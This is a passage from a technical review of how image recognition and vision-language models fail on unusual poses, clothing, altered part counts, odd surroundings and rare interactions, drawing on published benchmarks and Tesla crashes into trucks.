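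AlexNet's errors on poses selected to fool Inception-v3 are hardly any evidence that the two networks share weaknesses, because AlexNet fails on almost all poses. In a separate retraining experiment by the same team, it misclassified 99.67% of random poses, which had not been selected to fool any network. The wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors. Choosing at random among the 999 wrong labels would produce a match only about 0.1% of the time.

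The test with YOLOv3, an object detector, is more convincing because it has a comparison group. YOLOv3 was trained on MS COCO, a different photo dataset with 80 broader categories, and the team used only 13 objects that it detected well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Some of this gap may be due to how large the objects appeared, since they tended to be closer to the camera in the poses that Inception-v3 got right.

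Results varied widely between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the trailer truck in all 36 ordinary views, but in only 26 of the 1,350 difficult poses. YOLOv3's label for this object was "truck", so confusion between types of truck cannot explain the errors. The model still recognised the umbrella in about two thirds of the difficult poses.

### Larger networks and human observers

Four years later, Abbas and Deny (2022) found in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that very large networks with very large training sets were "quite robust" to unusual poses. One, Noisy Student EfficientNet, was trained partly on 300 million images, and another, SWAG, on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses, whereas Inception-v3 had failed on about 97%. The two were tested on different objects, so these figures are better evidence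 that robustness improved than of how much it improved.

A collection of billions of pictures probably contains many more buses seen from odd angles than ImageNet does. If so, some poses of the same objects were a semantic shift for Inception-v3 but not for SWAG, because the two models had different training data.

Large networks still had trouble with some rotations. Developers often rotate training pictures within the frame so that a network learns to ignore tilt. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained this way did well when an object turned within the plane of the picture, but worse when it turned out of that plane and showed a different side. The networks did worst when an object was 90 degrees from its usual pose, whatever the axis, as a truck is when it lies on its side. From behind, the truck looks much like a rotated picture of an ordinary truck, but from across the road it shows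 its roof or underside, which no rotation of an ordinary photograph reveals.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave the same test to 24 people, five vision networks and seven vision-language models. The pictures showed computer models of objects from 51 ImageNet categories without a background, with each object shown upright and in other orientations. Each picture came with two labels, one of them correct, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right.

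| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
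| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People with unlimited time, who took two seconds on average, recognized rotated objects as accurately as objects in their usual pose, while the vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. The networks still scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects within 10 degrees of their usual pose, which supports the cautious reading of the small angles reported by Alcorn and colleagues.

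The average of 67.1% makes the networks look worse than they would on unselected poses. The team had used EfficientNet to choose the pictures, and almost half of the rotated ones were poses that it had failed on, with its own wrong answer as the alternative label. EfficientNet itself did not take part in the comparison, but the other five networks tended to share its mistakes. They scored 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2%, little better than guessing, on those it had got wrong. If the second kind makes up 14.5% of random poses, as in Abbas and Deny's results, a rough estimate for unselected poses is

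$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

That is still far below human performance. Ollikka and colleagues report that on the easier pictures alone, people were almost perfect, while the best of the five networks, SWAG, reached 82%.

People who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made different mistakes. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matchsticks, while most people saw from its overall shape that it couldn't be one. People with 40 milliseconds struggled with a jellyfish that had the outline and colour of a lampshade. The networks identified the jellyfish, possibly from its surface pattern.

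The two Gemini models did almost as well as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues offer two possible explanations but can't tell which is right. A vision-language model receives both labels before it answers, so it can check each one against the picture, whereas the vision networks could only compare scores they had already computed. Alternatively, Gemini may have been trained on different data. The first explanation can't be complete, because the Claude models also received both labels and did badly.

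All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and several newer generations have since replaced them. The Gemini results show that human-level accuracy on this test was already possible then, but not that a model would name the same objects without two labels to choose from, or find them in a street scene.

### Do unusual clothes hide a pedestrian?

The evidence on clothing is much less clear than the evidence on pose. The survey's winter-clothes example comes from a study in which Rasouli and colleagues added 16 attribute labels to about 392,000 pedestrian samples in JAAD, a collection of driving videos from several countries. They then tested seven detectors, three older designs and four neural networks.

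All the detectors had their highest miss rates on children and on people with backpacks or umbrellas, who were rare in the data. The two best detectors also had trouble with people in hooded clothing. This is what one would expect if rare attributes cause failures.

But rarity is only one possible cause. Children are smaller than adults and often walk in groups, where detectors struggle to separate one person from the next, and an umbrella can hide a head. Attributes also occur together, which Rasouli and colleagues say makes the effect of any single one very hard to isolate. The detectors had trained on the same mixture of videos that the test pictures came from, so they had seen these attributes before, though rarely.

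Common attributes caused a different kind of error. Nearly half of the pedestrians carried a bag or backpack, and the detectors sometimes drew their box around the bag instead of the person. They had apparently learned, correctly, that a bag is good evidence of a pedestrian, but they wrongly used the bag's location as the person's.

The training sets differed by weather (clear, cloudy, both, or everything including rain and snow), not season, so a clear day in January counted as clear. In the test closest to the survey's summer-to-winter example, detectors trained on the Caltech pedestrian dataset, about ten hours of driving in sunny Los Angeles, were tested on JAAD videos that included rain and snow. Clothes differed between the two datasets, but so did the camera, the country and the streets.

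In the opposite test, the team trained detectors on JAAD and tested them on Caltech. The training mixture that included rain and snow worked best, even though the clear-weather set most resembled Caltech. MS-CNN, the strongest detector on JAAD, had a miss rate 7% lower with the full mixture than with clear weather alone, and 3% lower than with clear and cloudy weather together. Each training set contained about 6,500 pedestrians, so the gain did not come from having more of them. Rasouli and colleagues recommend varied weather partly because it brings variety in clothes and accessories, but it also brings wet roads and different light, and the experiment does not show which of these helped.

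Better data for a summer-to-winter test exist. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes street images collected across a large part of Europe in all four seasons, so someone could train a detector on the summer images and test it on the winter ones. This test would still not isolate the effect of clothing, because the paper notes that season, weather, time of day and place affect both what people wear and how many of them are in the street. Images from Leipzig, where it rained during recording, contained 1.8 pedestrians on average, compared with 9.5 in Lyon. Crowded images are harder for a detector because people overlap, so having fewer people outdoors in winter could hide a drop in accuracy caused by coats.

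A controlled test of clothing would show the same person in the same street and light, first in a T-shirt and then in a long coat, which a simulator can do easily. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) came close, using the driving simulator Carla to test one type of pedestrian in one kind of weather at a time. The team chose pedestrians in similar clothes so that clothing would not interfere with comparisons by gender, skin tone and body size. Gender and skin tone made little difference to detection, but small bodies, meaning children, were always harder to detect. The team also asked how clothing affects detection, but acknowledged that they had no data on the same person in different clothes.

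### A dog with five legs

Vision-language models allow another kind of test, because a user can ask them about an object's parts as well as its category. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 well-known animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs.

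The five models counted correctly in 2.12% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never gave the correct number, and the best model, GPT-4.1, gave it in 9.52% of cases. All five had named and counted everything correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures from the wider study, which also included logos, flags and board games. Vo and colleagues then asked yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models usually said yes, and only 25.11% of their answers were correct, well below chance.

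Across the whole study, 75.70% of answers matched the number or fact that would have been right for the unaltered version, so most of the errors were not random miscounts. The models seem to have recalled how many legs a dog has, for example, instead of counting the ones in the picture.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, which turn pixels into numbers for the language component. The classifier identified the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy, so the vision components had captured the extra leg, but the models failed to use that information later on. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped only slightly.

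Newer models do better but still fail often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) introduced 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The paper tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers.

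| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best on altered pictures | not given separately | 64.6% |

When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. The human figures come from a majority vote among 25 people for each picture, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower, but not by enough to close the 48-point gap.

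The scores of 2.12% and 49.5% come from different tests, so the rise does not measure progress. Vo and colleagues' animal test contained only added legs, while the 2026 test covers 228 kinds of parts. Some subjects are also far easier than others. The models scored 82% on houses and 20% on insects and other bugs. The multiple-choice format accounts for little of the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main test. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

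Missing parts caused more trouble than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This matters in practice because removal is the more realistic change. Three-legged dogs, for example, are more common than five-legged ones.

### Knowing the category and misreporting the attribute

The models gave the wrong category in the pose experiments, but the category was probably not the problem in the counting experiments. A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged puma has seems to have recognised the animal, or at least that it is a mammal, and then given the usual number of legs.

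The tests support this indirectly, because neither study asked the models to name the altered objects. Vo and colleagues checked naming only on unaltered pictures, and Alzahrani and colleagues named the subject in the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed, so the picture alone was enough to prompt the usual number. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. That increase would be strange if the models had been failing to recognise the subject.

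But the gain was small, and the blurring could not hide the subject completely, because a single unblurred leg can reveal that the animal is a bird. A direct test would ask each model what an altered picture shows and how many parts the subject has, then count how often the model gets only the first answer right.

The errors also seem to depend on which parts of the image a model attends to. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave less weight to the relevant parts of an image when they answered with the usual number, and that artificially increasing this weight reduced the errors. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts directing two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL-A3B, to specific areas of the image could remove the bias. These prompts worked better than Vo and colleagues' general instruction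 to rely on the image, but the user must know in advance which part of the image is unusual.

Miscounting an object's parts would be harmless in a system that needs only the label "pedestrian" or "truck", but such errors matter when the system acts on a description. For example, a model could correctly identify a truck ahead but wrongly report that it is upright and moving with the traffic, because trucks usually are. An evaluation that scored only the category would miss this mistake. The counting tests don't show that models make it, because they changed the number of parts and not the position of the whole object.

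## Controlled tests with unusual surroundings and interactions

A recognition model can fail on an ordinary-looking object because it is in an unusual place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with photographs of cows run through a commercial labelling service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach scene, it returned "mammal", which is correct but vague.

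The pose experiments placed objects on a plain grey background, which removed their surroundings. Most of the experiments below instead keep the object the same and change what is around it.

### How a pasture becomes evidence for a cow

If most animals in the training pictures of pastures are cows, grass becomes evidence for "cow", even though it isn't part of the animal. Bayes' rule shows how this evidence combines with evidence from the object itself. Let $o$ be the object's pixels and $s$ its surroundings. Then

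$$\frac{p(\text{cow} \mid o,s)}{p(\text{not cow} \mid o,s)} = \frac{p(o \mid \text{cow})}{p(o \mid \text{not cow})} \times \frac{p(\text{cow} \mid s)}{p(\text{not cow} \mid s)}$$

This form assumes that, once the category is known, the surroundings provide no further information about the object's pixels. A neural network that predicts its training labels well has to produce roughly the same answers as the formula, even though no one programs the formula into it.

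Suppose a camera captures a blurry brown animal, and its pixels favour "cow" by 4 to 1. In the training pictures, the odds that an animal is a cow are 9 to 1 in a pasture and 1 to 99 on a beach, where most animals are dogs. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Odds from surroundings | Odds from the object's pixels | Combined odds | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
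| Beach | 1 to 99 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |

The 4% is correct if the beaches where the model is used are like those in training. On such beaches, 96% of the animals that look like this are not cows, and a model that uses the surroundings will make fewer mistakes than one that ignores them. But its mistakes will fall on the few cows that do visit beaches. If the model is then used on a coast where half of the animals are cows, the correct probability rises to 80%, while the model still gives 4%.

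In a clearer picture, with the cow close and sharp, its pixels might favour "cow" by 10,000 to 1, which raises the probability on the beach to 99%. Surroundings should therefore decide the label only when the object is hard to identify, such as when it is small, distant or half-hidden. A model that misses a large, sharp cow on a beach has either learned too little about cows or given too much weight to the sand.

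### Missing, mislabelling and misreading

An overturned truck across a motorway can cause three different failures, and a test has to record something different to detect each one.

| Failure | What the model reports | What a test must record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the object | Nothing where the truck is | Whether any box covers the truck |
| Mislabelling it | "Building" | The label on that box |
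| Misreading the relation | "Truck", driving upright along the lane | A separate answer about the truck's position or movement |

As with the miscounted legs, a correct label can hide a mistake about how an object relates to its surroundings. For example, a model may correctly identify traffic lights carried on the back of a truck but wrongly treat them as signals for the road.

The failures also have different consequences. A car may still brake for a truck that its camera system labels "building", but if the system reports a stationary truck as moving, the car may wait for it to drive on.

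### The same animals in front of new cameras

Beery and colleagues used the cow photographs as an illustration and ran their main experiment on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Biologists had placed them in the American Southwest to monitor wildlife. The team selected 57,868 images from 20 locations and sorted the animals into 15 classes, such as coyote, bobcat and bird.

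They trained their models on images from ten locations and tested them on images taken there on different days. They also tested them on images from nine new locations, and used one more new location to choose between versions of each model. All the locations were in the same region, so they had the same kinds of animals.

Beery and colleagues tested labelling animals and finding them separately. They measured the error rate of a classifier, Inception-v3, at naming the species, and the mean average precision (mAP) of a detector, Faster R-CNN, at drawing boxes around animals. mAP runs from 0 to 100% and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. They tested two versions of the detector, which is why there are ranges below.

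| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Classification error, image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Detection score, single images | 77.1–77.6% | 70.2–71.4% |
| Detection score, most confident result in a burst of images | 84.8–86.2% | 84.1–85.4% |

The models mislabelled animals more than twice as often at new locations, but they were not much worse at finding them. The difference almost disappeared when the detector could use a whole burst of one to five images.

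Cropping the images to the animal removes most of the surroundings. If the surroundings were the only problem, cropping should have closed the gap between familiar and new locations. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. One reason may be that a rectangular crop still includes some background. Another may be that each new location has a different camera. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash, and that difference is corruption, not a change of surroundings.

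The animals' poses also varied. The classifier mislabelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. The mix of species differed between locations, but Beery and colleagues found it similar across the two test sets and thought it unlikely to explain the drop in performance.

These are real photographs, so pasting cannot have caused the errors. But the study is a weak example of a rare interaction, because a bobcat beside an unfamiliar bush is doing nothing unusual. The result is worrying because a model that has trouble with such an ordinary change is very unlikely to recognize a cow on a beach.

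Adding more training images from the same locations barely improved the classifier's accuracy at new locations. Its accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" when models were used in a new region. They attributed this to changes in background and also to species the models had never seen, which is a case of novelty. Their remedy used a general animal detector to find the animals and a separate classifier, trained on a small set of local images, to identify them.

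*WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 images with pictures from the African savanna to test models across regions. It lists poor light, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animals among the difficulties. Most of the species also differ between continents, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of surroundings.

### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the scene in small steps, running a detector at each position. One pair of photographs could produce about a thousand test images. The photographs came from MS COCO, the detectors' training dataset, so every pasted object belonged to a known category.

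The best-known example in "The Elephant in the Room" is a photo of a living room with an elephant pasted into it. The detector, one of the most accurate available at the time, missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at another. With the elephant in the image, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed its label for a real chair to "couch".

Rosenfeld and colleagues reported rates only for these changes to other objects. For 29 images, they compared the detector's boxes before and after pasting and scored the match, with 1 being perfect. They counted a position as affected if the score fell below a threshold.

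| | Affected at a threshold of 0.5 | Affected at a threshold of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| Positions where the pasted object covered no other object | 4.5% | 22.4% |

The 0.5 threshold is more useful than 0.99, which is so strict that even a slight shift in a box counts as a change. Most of the effect at 0.5 came from the pasted object covering something. The remaining 4.5% is stranger, because the detector changed its results for objects still in full view.

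Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this may happen partly through the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes. Suppose the detector normally finds a table and discards a lower-scoring box that overlaps it. If a pasted object lowers the table's score, the detector may keep that overlapping box and, as a result, discard another box further away.

The study doesn't report how often detectors missed or mislabelled the pasted objects themselves, so it can't show how common such failures are.

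Pasting artefacts could explain part of the result. Cutting out an object leaves an abrupt edge, and the authors acknowledge that a detector's training data may not have included such edges. A pasted object can also have the wrong size, lighting or perspective for its new scene. For example, a person may appear larger than a bus.

The team also copied objects to another position within the same photograph. The detector still made strange errors, even though the objects already belonged in the scene. This suggests that surroundings alone don't explain the errors, and that cut edges and hidden parts may contribute. However, some of the wrong labels did fit their surroundings. The detector called the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a plant a "handbag" or "cup" when it was near someone's hand.

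In another test, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking out everything outside the detector's box did not change the label, but blanking out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat corrected it to "cat". Rosenfeld and colleagues then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". Pixels that weren't part of the cat had influenced its label from both inside and outside the box. They call this "feature interference" and believe it causes most of the failures they saw. They also consider errors that seem to come from context a special case of it. This explanation is plausible, but a single example is weak evidence for such a general claim.

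A better design would be to paste each object into two scenes, one usual and one unusual. For example, a cow cut from a photo of one pasture could be pasted into another pasture and onto a beach, at the same size and with equally rough edges. Since the edges would affect both pictures, a higher failure rate in the beach scenes would be due to the background.

### Rare things that people do with objects

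In the tests so far, the only relation was that an object was in a place. Human-object interaction detection is more demanding because a system has to find a person and an object in a photograph and name what the person is doing with the object, such as riding a bicycle or carrying it.

The standard benchmark, HICO-DET, has 38,118 training images and 9,658 test images. Its 80 objects and 117 verbs form 600 categories of interaction, 138 of which count as rare because they have fewer than ten training examples (Chen and Yanai, 2026, *HOIBlender*). A prediction is correct only if the boxes around the person and the object are both in the right place and the interaction has the right label.

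*Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares systems from several years. The scores below are mAP percentages.

| System | Rare interactions | Other interactions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPIC (2021) | 23.92 | 31.69 | −7.77 |
| GEN-VLKT (2022) | 31.18 | 36.08 | −4.90 |
| PViC (2023) | 44.61 | 44.24 | +0.37 |
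| HOI-IDiff (2025) | 48.36 | 47.52 | +0.84 |
| LINK (2026) | 53.63 | 47.60 | +6.03 |

LINK has the highest overall score in the comparison, at 49.06%. Rare interactions now score higher than common ones. *ScriptHOI* (2026) also reports a higher score for rare interactions, 41.4% against 39.6%, in a version of the test that makes the objects easier to find.

An experiment by Chen and Yanai suggests why. Their largest system uses BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to supply extra information about each image and to turn the names of the interactions into numbers that serve as the classifier's starting weights. Names with similar meanings get similar weights, so a category such as "riding a cow" can start close to "riding a horse" before the system has trained on an example of either.

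| Version of Chen and Yanai's system | Rare | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43.21 | 44.86 |
| Without the part that decodes verbs | 42.11 | 44.46 |
| Without that part and without BLIP-2 | 24.69 | 37.12 |

Removing BLIP-2 as well as the verb decoder lowered performance by a further 17 points on rare interactions, but by only 7 on the others. Knowledge from outside HICO-DET evidently helped most with interactions that had few examples in HICO-DET.

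Results from HarnessHOI, a system Cai and colleagues built around the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, make it harder to decide what "rare" means. They used HICO-DET's training images to choose the system's prompts but did not train the model on them. HarnessHOI scored 41.63% on rare interactions and 30.68% on the others. A shortage of training examples in HICO-DET cannot have affected it much, so the rare categories may simply be easier to recognise, or Qwen may have seen many similar pictures elsewhere. If the rare categories are about 11 points easier, having few training examples could still have lowered LINK's score on them, despite its 6-point advantage.

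Some researchers therefore remove categories from the training data entirely. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) describes a common version of this test, which removes 120 rare interactions from training but keeps them in the test set. A system may have learned "ride" and "cow" separately but must recognise the combination. Another version removes verbs, so the action is new. Cai and colleagues report results on both tests for an earlier system, GEN-VLKT, and for the strongest version of a recent one, DA-HOI.

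| What training left out | System | Left-out interactions | Interactions seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combinations | GEN-VLKT (2022) | 21.36 | 32.91 |
| Rare combinations | DA-HOI (2026) | 43.30 | 45.19 |
| Verbs | GEN-VLKT (2022) | 20.96 | 30.23 |
| Verbs | DA-HOI (2026) | 36.88 | 45.66 |

The gap has fallen from about 12 points to 2 for new combinations of familiar parts, but it has hardly changed for new verbs. It is 9 points there for both systems, although both have become much better overall. These combinations and verbs are new only relative to HICO-DET, since the vision-language models these systems use were probably trained on other pictures of the same actions.

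A system with an overall score near 50% still makes many errors of every kind, and HICO-DET's main score doesn't separate them. The system gets no credit whether it misses a bicycle or reports that someone standing beside the bicycle is riding it. An alternative setting scores each interaction only on images known to contain its object. LINK's scores rise by just 2 to 3 points in this setting, so false alarms on images without the object account for little of its error. *ScriptHOI* describes a type of false alarm triggered "by object affordance alone", meaning that the system infers an action from what an object is normally for. In these cases, the system labels the person and the object correctly but misreads the relation between them.

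HICO-DET also measures rarity by counting examples in one dataset, so its rare interactions include ordinary acts that people seldom photograph. The UnRel dataset of 2017 is closer to the case of the overturned truck, because it collects photographs of relations that are unusual in real life. A high score on HICO-DET's rare categories doesn't show that a system would do well on photographs like these.

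### Pictures that contradict common sense

Researchers can use an image generator to create scenes that would be hard to find and photograph. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built the ContraSense benchmark this way in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to write captions for pictures that violate common sense, along with six multiple-choice questions about each picture. An image generator, FLUX.1-dev, then turned the captions into pictures. Five people checked the results and removed items if the picture did not match its caption or the question gave away the answer. From 18,000 candidates, they kept 4,698 questions, six for each of 783 pictures.

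The pictures break expectations in five ways. Some show an object in an unlikely place (a boat in a bathroom), with an odd attribute (a black banana) or at the wrong size (a cat towering over buildings). Others show something physically impossible, such as a floating glass of water, or an object in a state that makes no sense, such as a burning ice cube. Of these examples, only the boat is a clear case of rare interaction, while the banana is an attribute difference.

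Lin and colleagues also generated ordinary pictures with similar questions. Each score below is the percentage of pictures for which a model answered all six questions correctly.

| | Contradictory pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.04 | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.03 | 86.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.02 | 91.95 |
| GPT-4o | 52.11 | 85.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.98 | 85.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.13 | 80.72 |
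| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.55 | 81.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 36.91 | 79.18 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 35.89 | 80.97 |

Scores fall by 37 points on average. One wrong answer fails a picture, so this scoring is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If GPT-4.1 made only one mistake on each picture it failed, it answered 93% of all questions correctly. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

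All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the benchmark doesn't show how current models would perform. The 2026 counting test included newer models but did not change an object's surroundings.

Objects in unlikely places were the easiest of the five kinds. On average, the models passed 50% of those pictures, compared with 46% for odd attributes and 41% for objects in a senseless state. Lin and colleagues suggest that a clash between an object and its scene is easier to notice than a wrong colour. The categories overlap, however, because one picture can be unusual in several ways.

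To measure how well models could answer from expectations alone, the team replaced the pictures with random noise and asked one type of question again. The models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly on average for ordinary pictures, but their accuracy was far lower for contradictory ones. The high score on ordinary pictures also weakens the main comparison, because it shows that at least one of the six questions about each ordinary picture required no vision. Part of the 37-point fall therefore comes from replacing an easy question with one that requires looking at the picture.

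The team then selected questions whose answers directly contradict what usually occurs together. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%.

| Question about | GPT-4.1 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is present | 46.0% | 37.3% |
| Its colour | 35.0% | 32.9% |
| How many there are | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| Whether an object is counterintuitive | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| How two objects relate | 45.7% | 41.9% |
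| Which description fits the odd scene | 71.6% | 44.6% |

According to the paper's text, nearly all models did worst at naming the object, but in its figures this is true of only one of the eight. GPT-4.1 mislabelled the object about as often as it misread the relation. It was much better at choosing a description of the whole odd scene than at answering questions about the scene's details, perhaps because an overall impression is enough to rule out four wrong descriptions.

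Some errors arose because the models tended to choose options A and C and avoid E, whatever the picture or question. The scoring program may have added to the apparent preference for A, because it counted any response without a recognisable letter as A.

### When the model knows where to look

Showing a model where the unusual object is can help separate a failure to find it from a failure to describe it. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) used photographs in which one object differs from a group of similar ones. Models received a list of seven features, including colour, size and location, and had to select those in which the object differed. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missing features and wrongly added ones, was 47.6. It was 47.3 when the team gave the model the object's coordinates and 42.6 when they drew a red box around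 the object.

Finding the object was therefore probably not GPT-4o's main difficulty. But an object can differ from the others in several ways at once, and people might disagree about whether a striped cup among plain ones differs in colour, pattern or both. On artificial images with only one difference, GPT-4o scored 89.2 without a hint.

A newer model benefits much more from help with intermediate steps. When Cai and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-9B to list all the interactions in HICO-DET's pictures directly, it scored 15.62%. When their system first located the people and objects and then queried the same model about particular pairs, the score rose to 31.45%. Further steps, including a closer look at unclear areas, raised it only to 33.20%. Much of a model's apparent inability to recognize relations can therefore come from having to find, label and relate everything at once.

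## Crashes, recalls and audits of systems in use

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a truck lying on its side across a motorway in Taiwan. Ferreira and colleagues cite this crash as their example of a known object in an uncommon relation to its surroundings. Traffic camera footage leaves no doubt about what the car hit, but it is much less clear whether the car's software recognised the truck.

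The distinction matters because a driving system can recognise an object and still crash into it. These systems usually work in stages. Perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where each one will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed. If a system fails to label an overturned truck because its training data contained hardly any, that is semantic shift. If it labels the truck correctly but expects it to drive on, the fault lies in a later stage.

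### An overturned truck in Taiwan

According to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020), the truck rolled over at 6:35 a.m., and the Tesla hit it nine minutes later. The Tesla's driver, surnamed Huang, told police that he had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 110 km/h and expected it to stop for obstacles.

Other outlets report his claim differently. Autoblog's *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi* (2020) translates a Taiwanese report in which he mentioned only a "vehicle assist system", which could mean cruise control without automatic steering. According to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020), he said Autopilot was on but the more advanced Full Self-Driving feature was not. All these versions come from him, and he had an obvious reason to blame the car. Neither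 Taiwan News nor Autoblog cites data from the car to confirm his account.

The video shows that the car braked too late, but it doesn't show why. The truck's driver was standing in the road to warn traffic and had to jump aside. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* places him 25 to 30 metres from the truck and describes smoke coming off the Tesla's tyres as it reached him. Stumpf puts the smoke about two seconds before the impact. If the car was travelling at 110 km/h and braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have been about 47 metres from the truck at that point and needed about 67 metres to stop, so both estimates are consistent with a crash. Huang said he had pressed the brake himself.

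Taiwan News collected several explanations for the crash. A Tesla owner who had seen the footage guessed that the sensors couldn't detect the truck's odd shape, which would be semantic shift. Other owners suggested that the truck's white paint or the sun had made it hard to see, and glare would be corruption. A car expert quoted in the Taiwanese press said that the automatic brake responded only to moving vehicles and would only give a warning about a stationary one. If so, the car might also have hit an upright truck parked in the same place. None of these people is reported to have had access to the car's data, and the police were still investigating.

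The truck's shape may not be the whole explanation, because the car was also heading straight for the truck's driver, an upright adult in daylight. A motorway lane is an unusual place for a pedestrian, but his outline was ordinary. If Autopilot was on and responded to neither the man nor the truck, something other than the truck's position may have been wrong.

### An upright truck in Florida

Stumpf compared the Taiwan crash to one four years earlier in which a Tesla hit an upright truck. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a tractor-trailer turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

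*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows from this car's data that Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and that the collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on. The cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. The data contain no sign that any system identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

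The car's emergency braking could react to an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. A simple mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The system probably missed the object altogether, although the NTSB could not check what the camera had captured. The images that investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an unrelated event.

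The known category here is the truck, and the relation that might count as unusual is that it was crossing the road side-on. Trucks often cross roads, and the NTSB cites a figure of 36% for the share of crashes that happen at intersections. The crossing truck was unusual, if at all, only for this system, which Tesla had designed to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. According to the NTSB, the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

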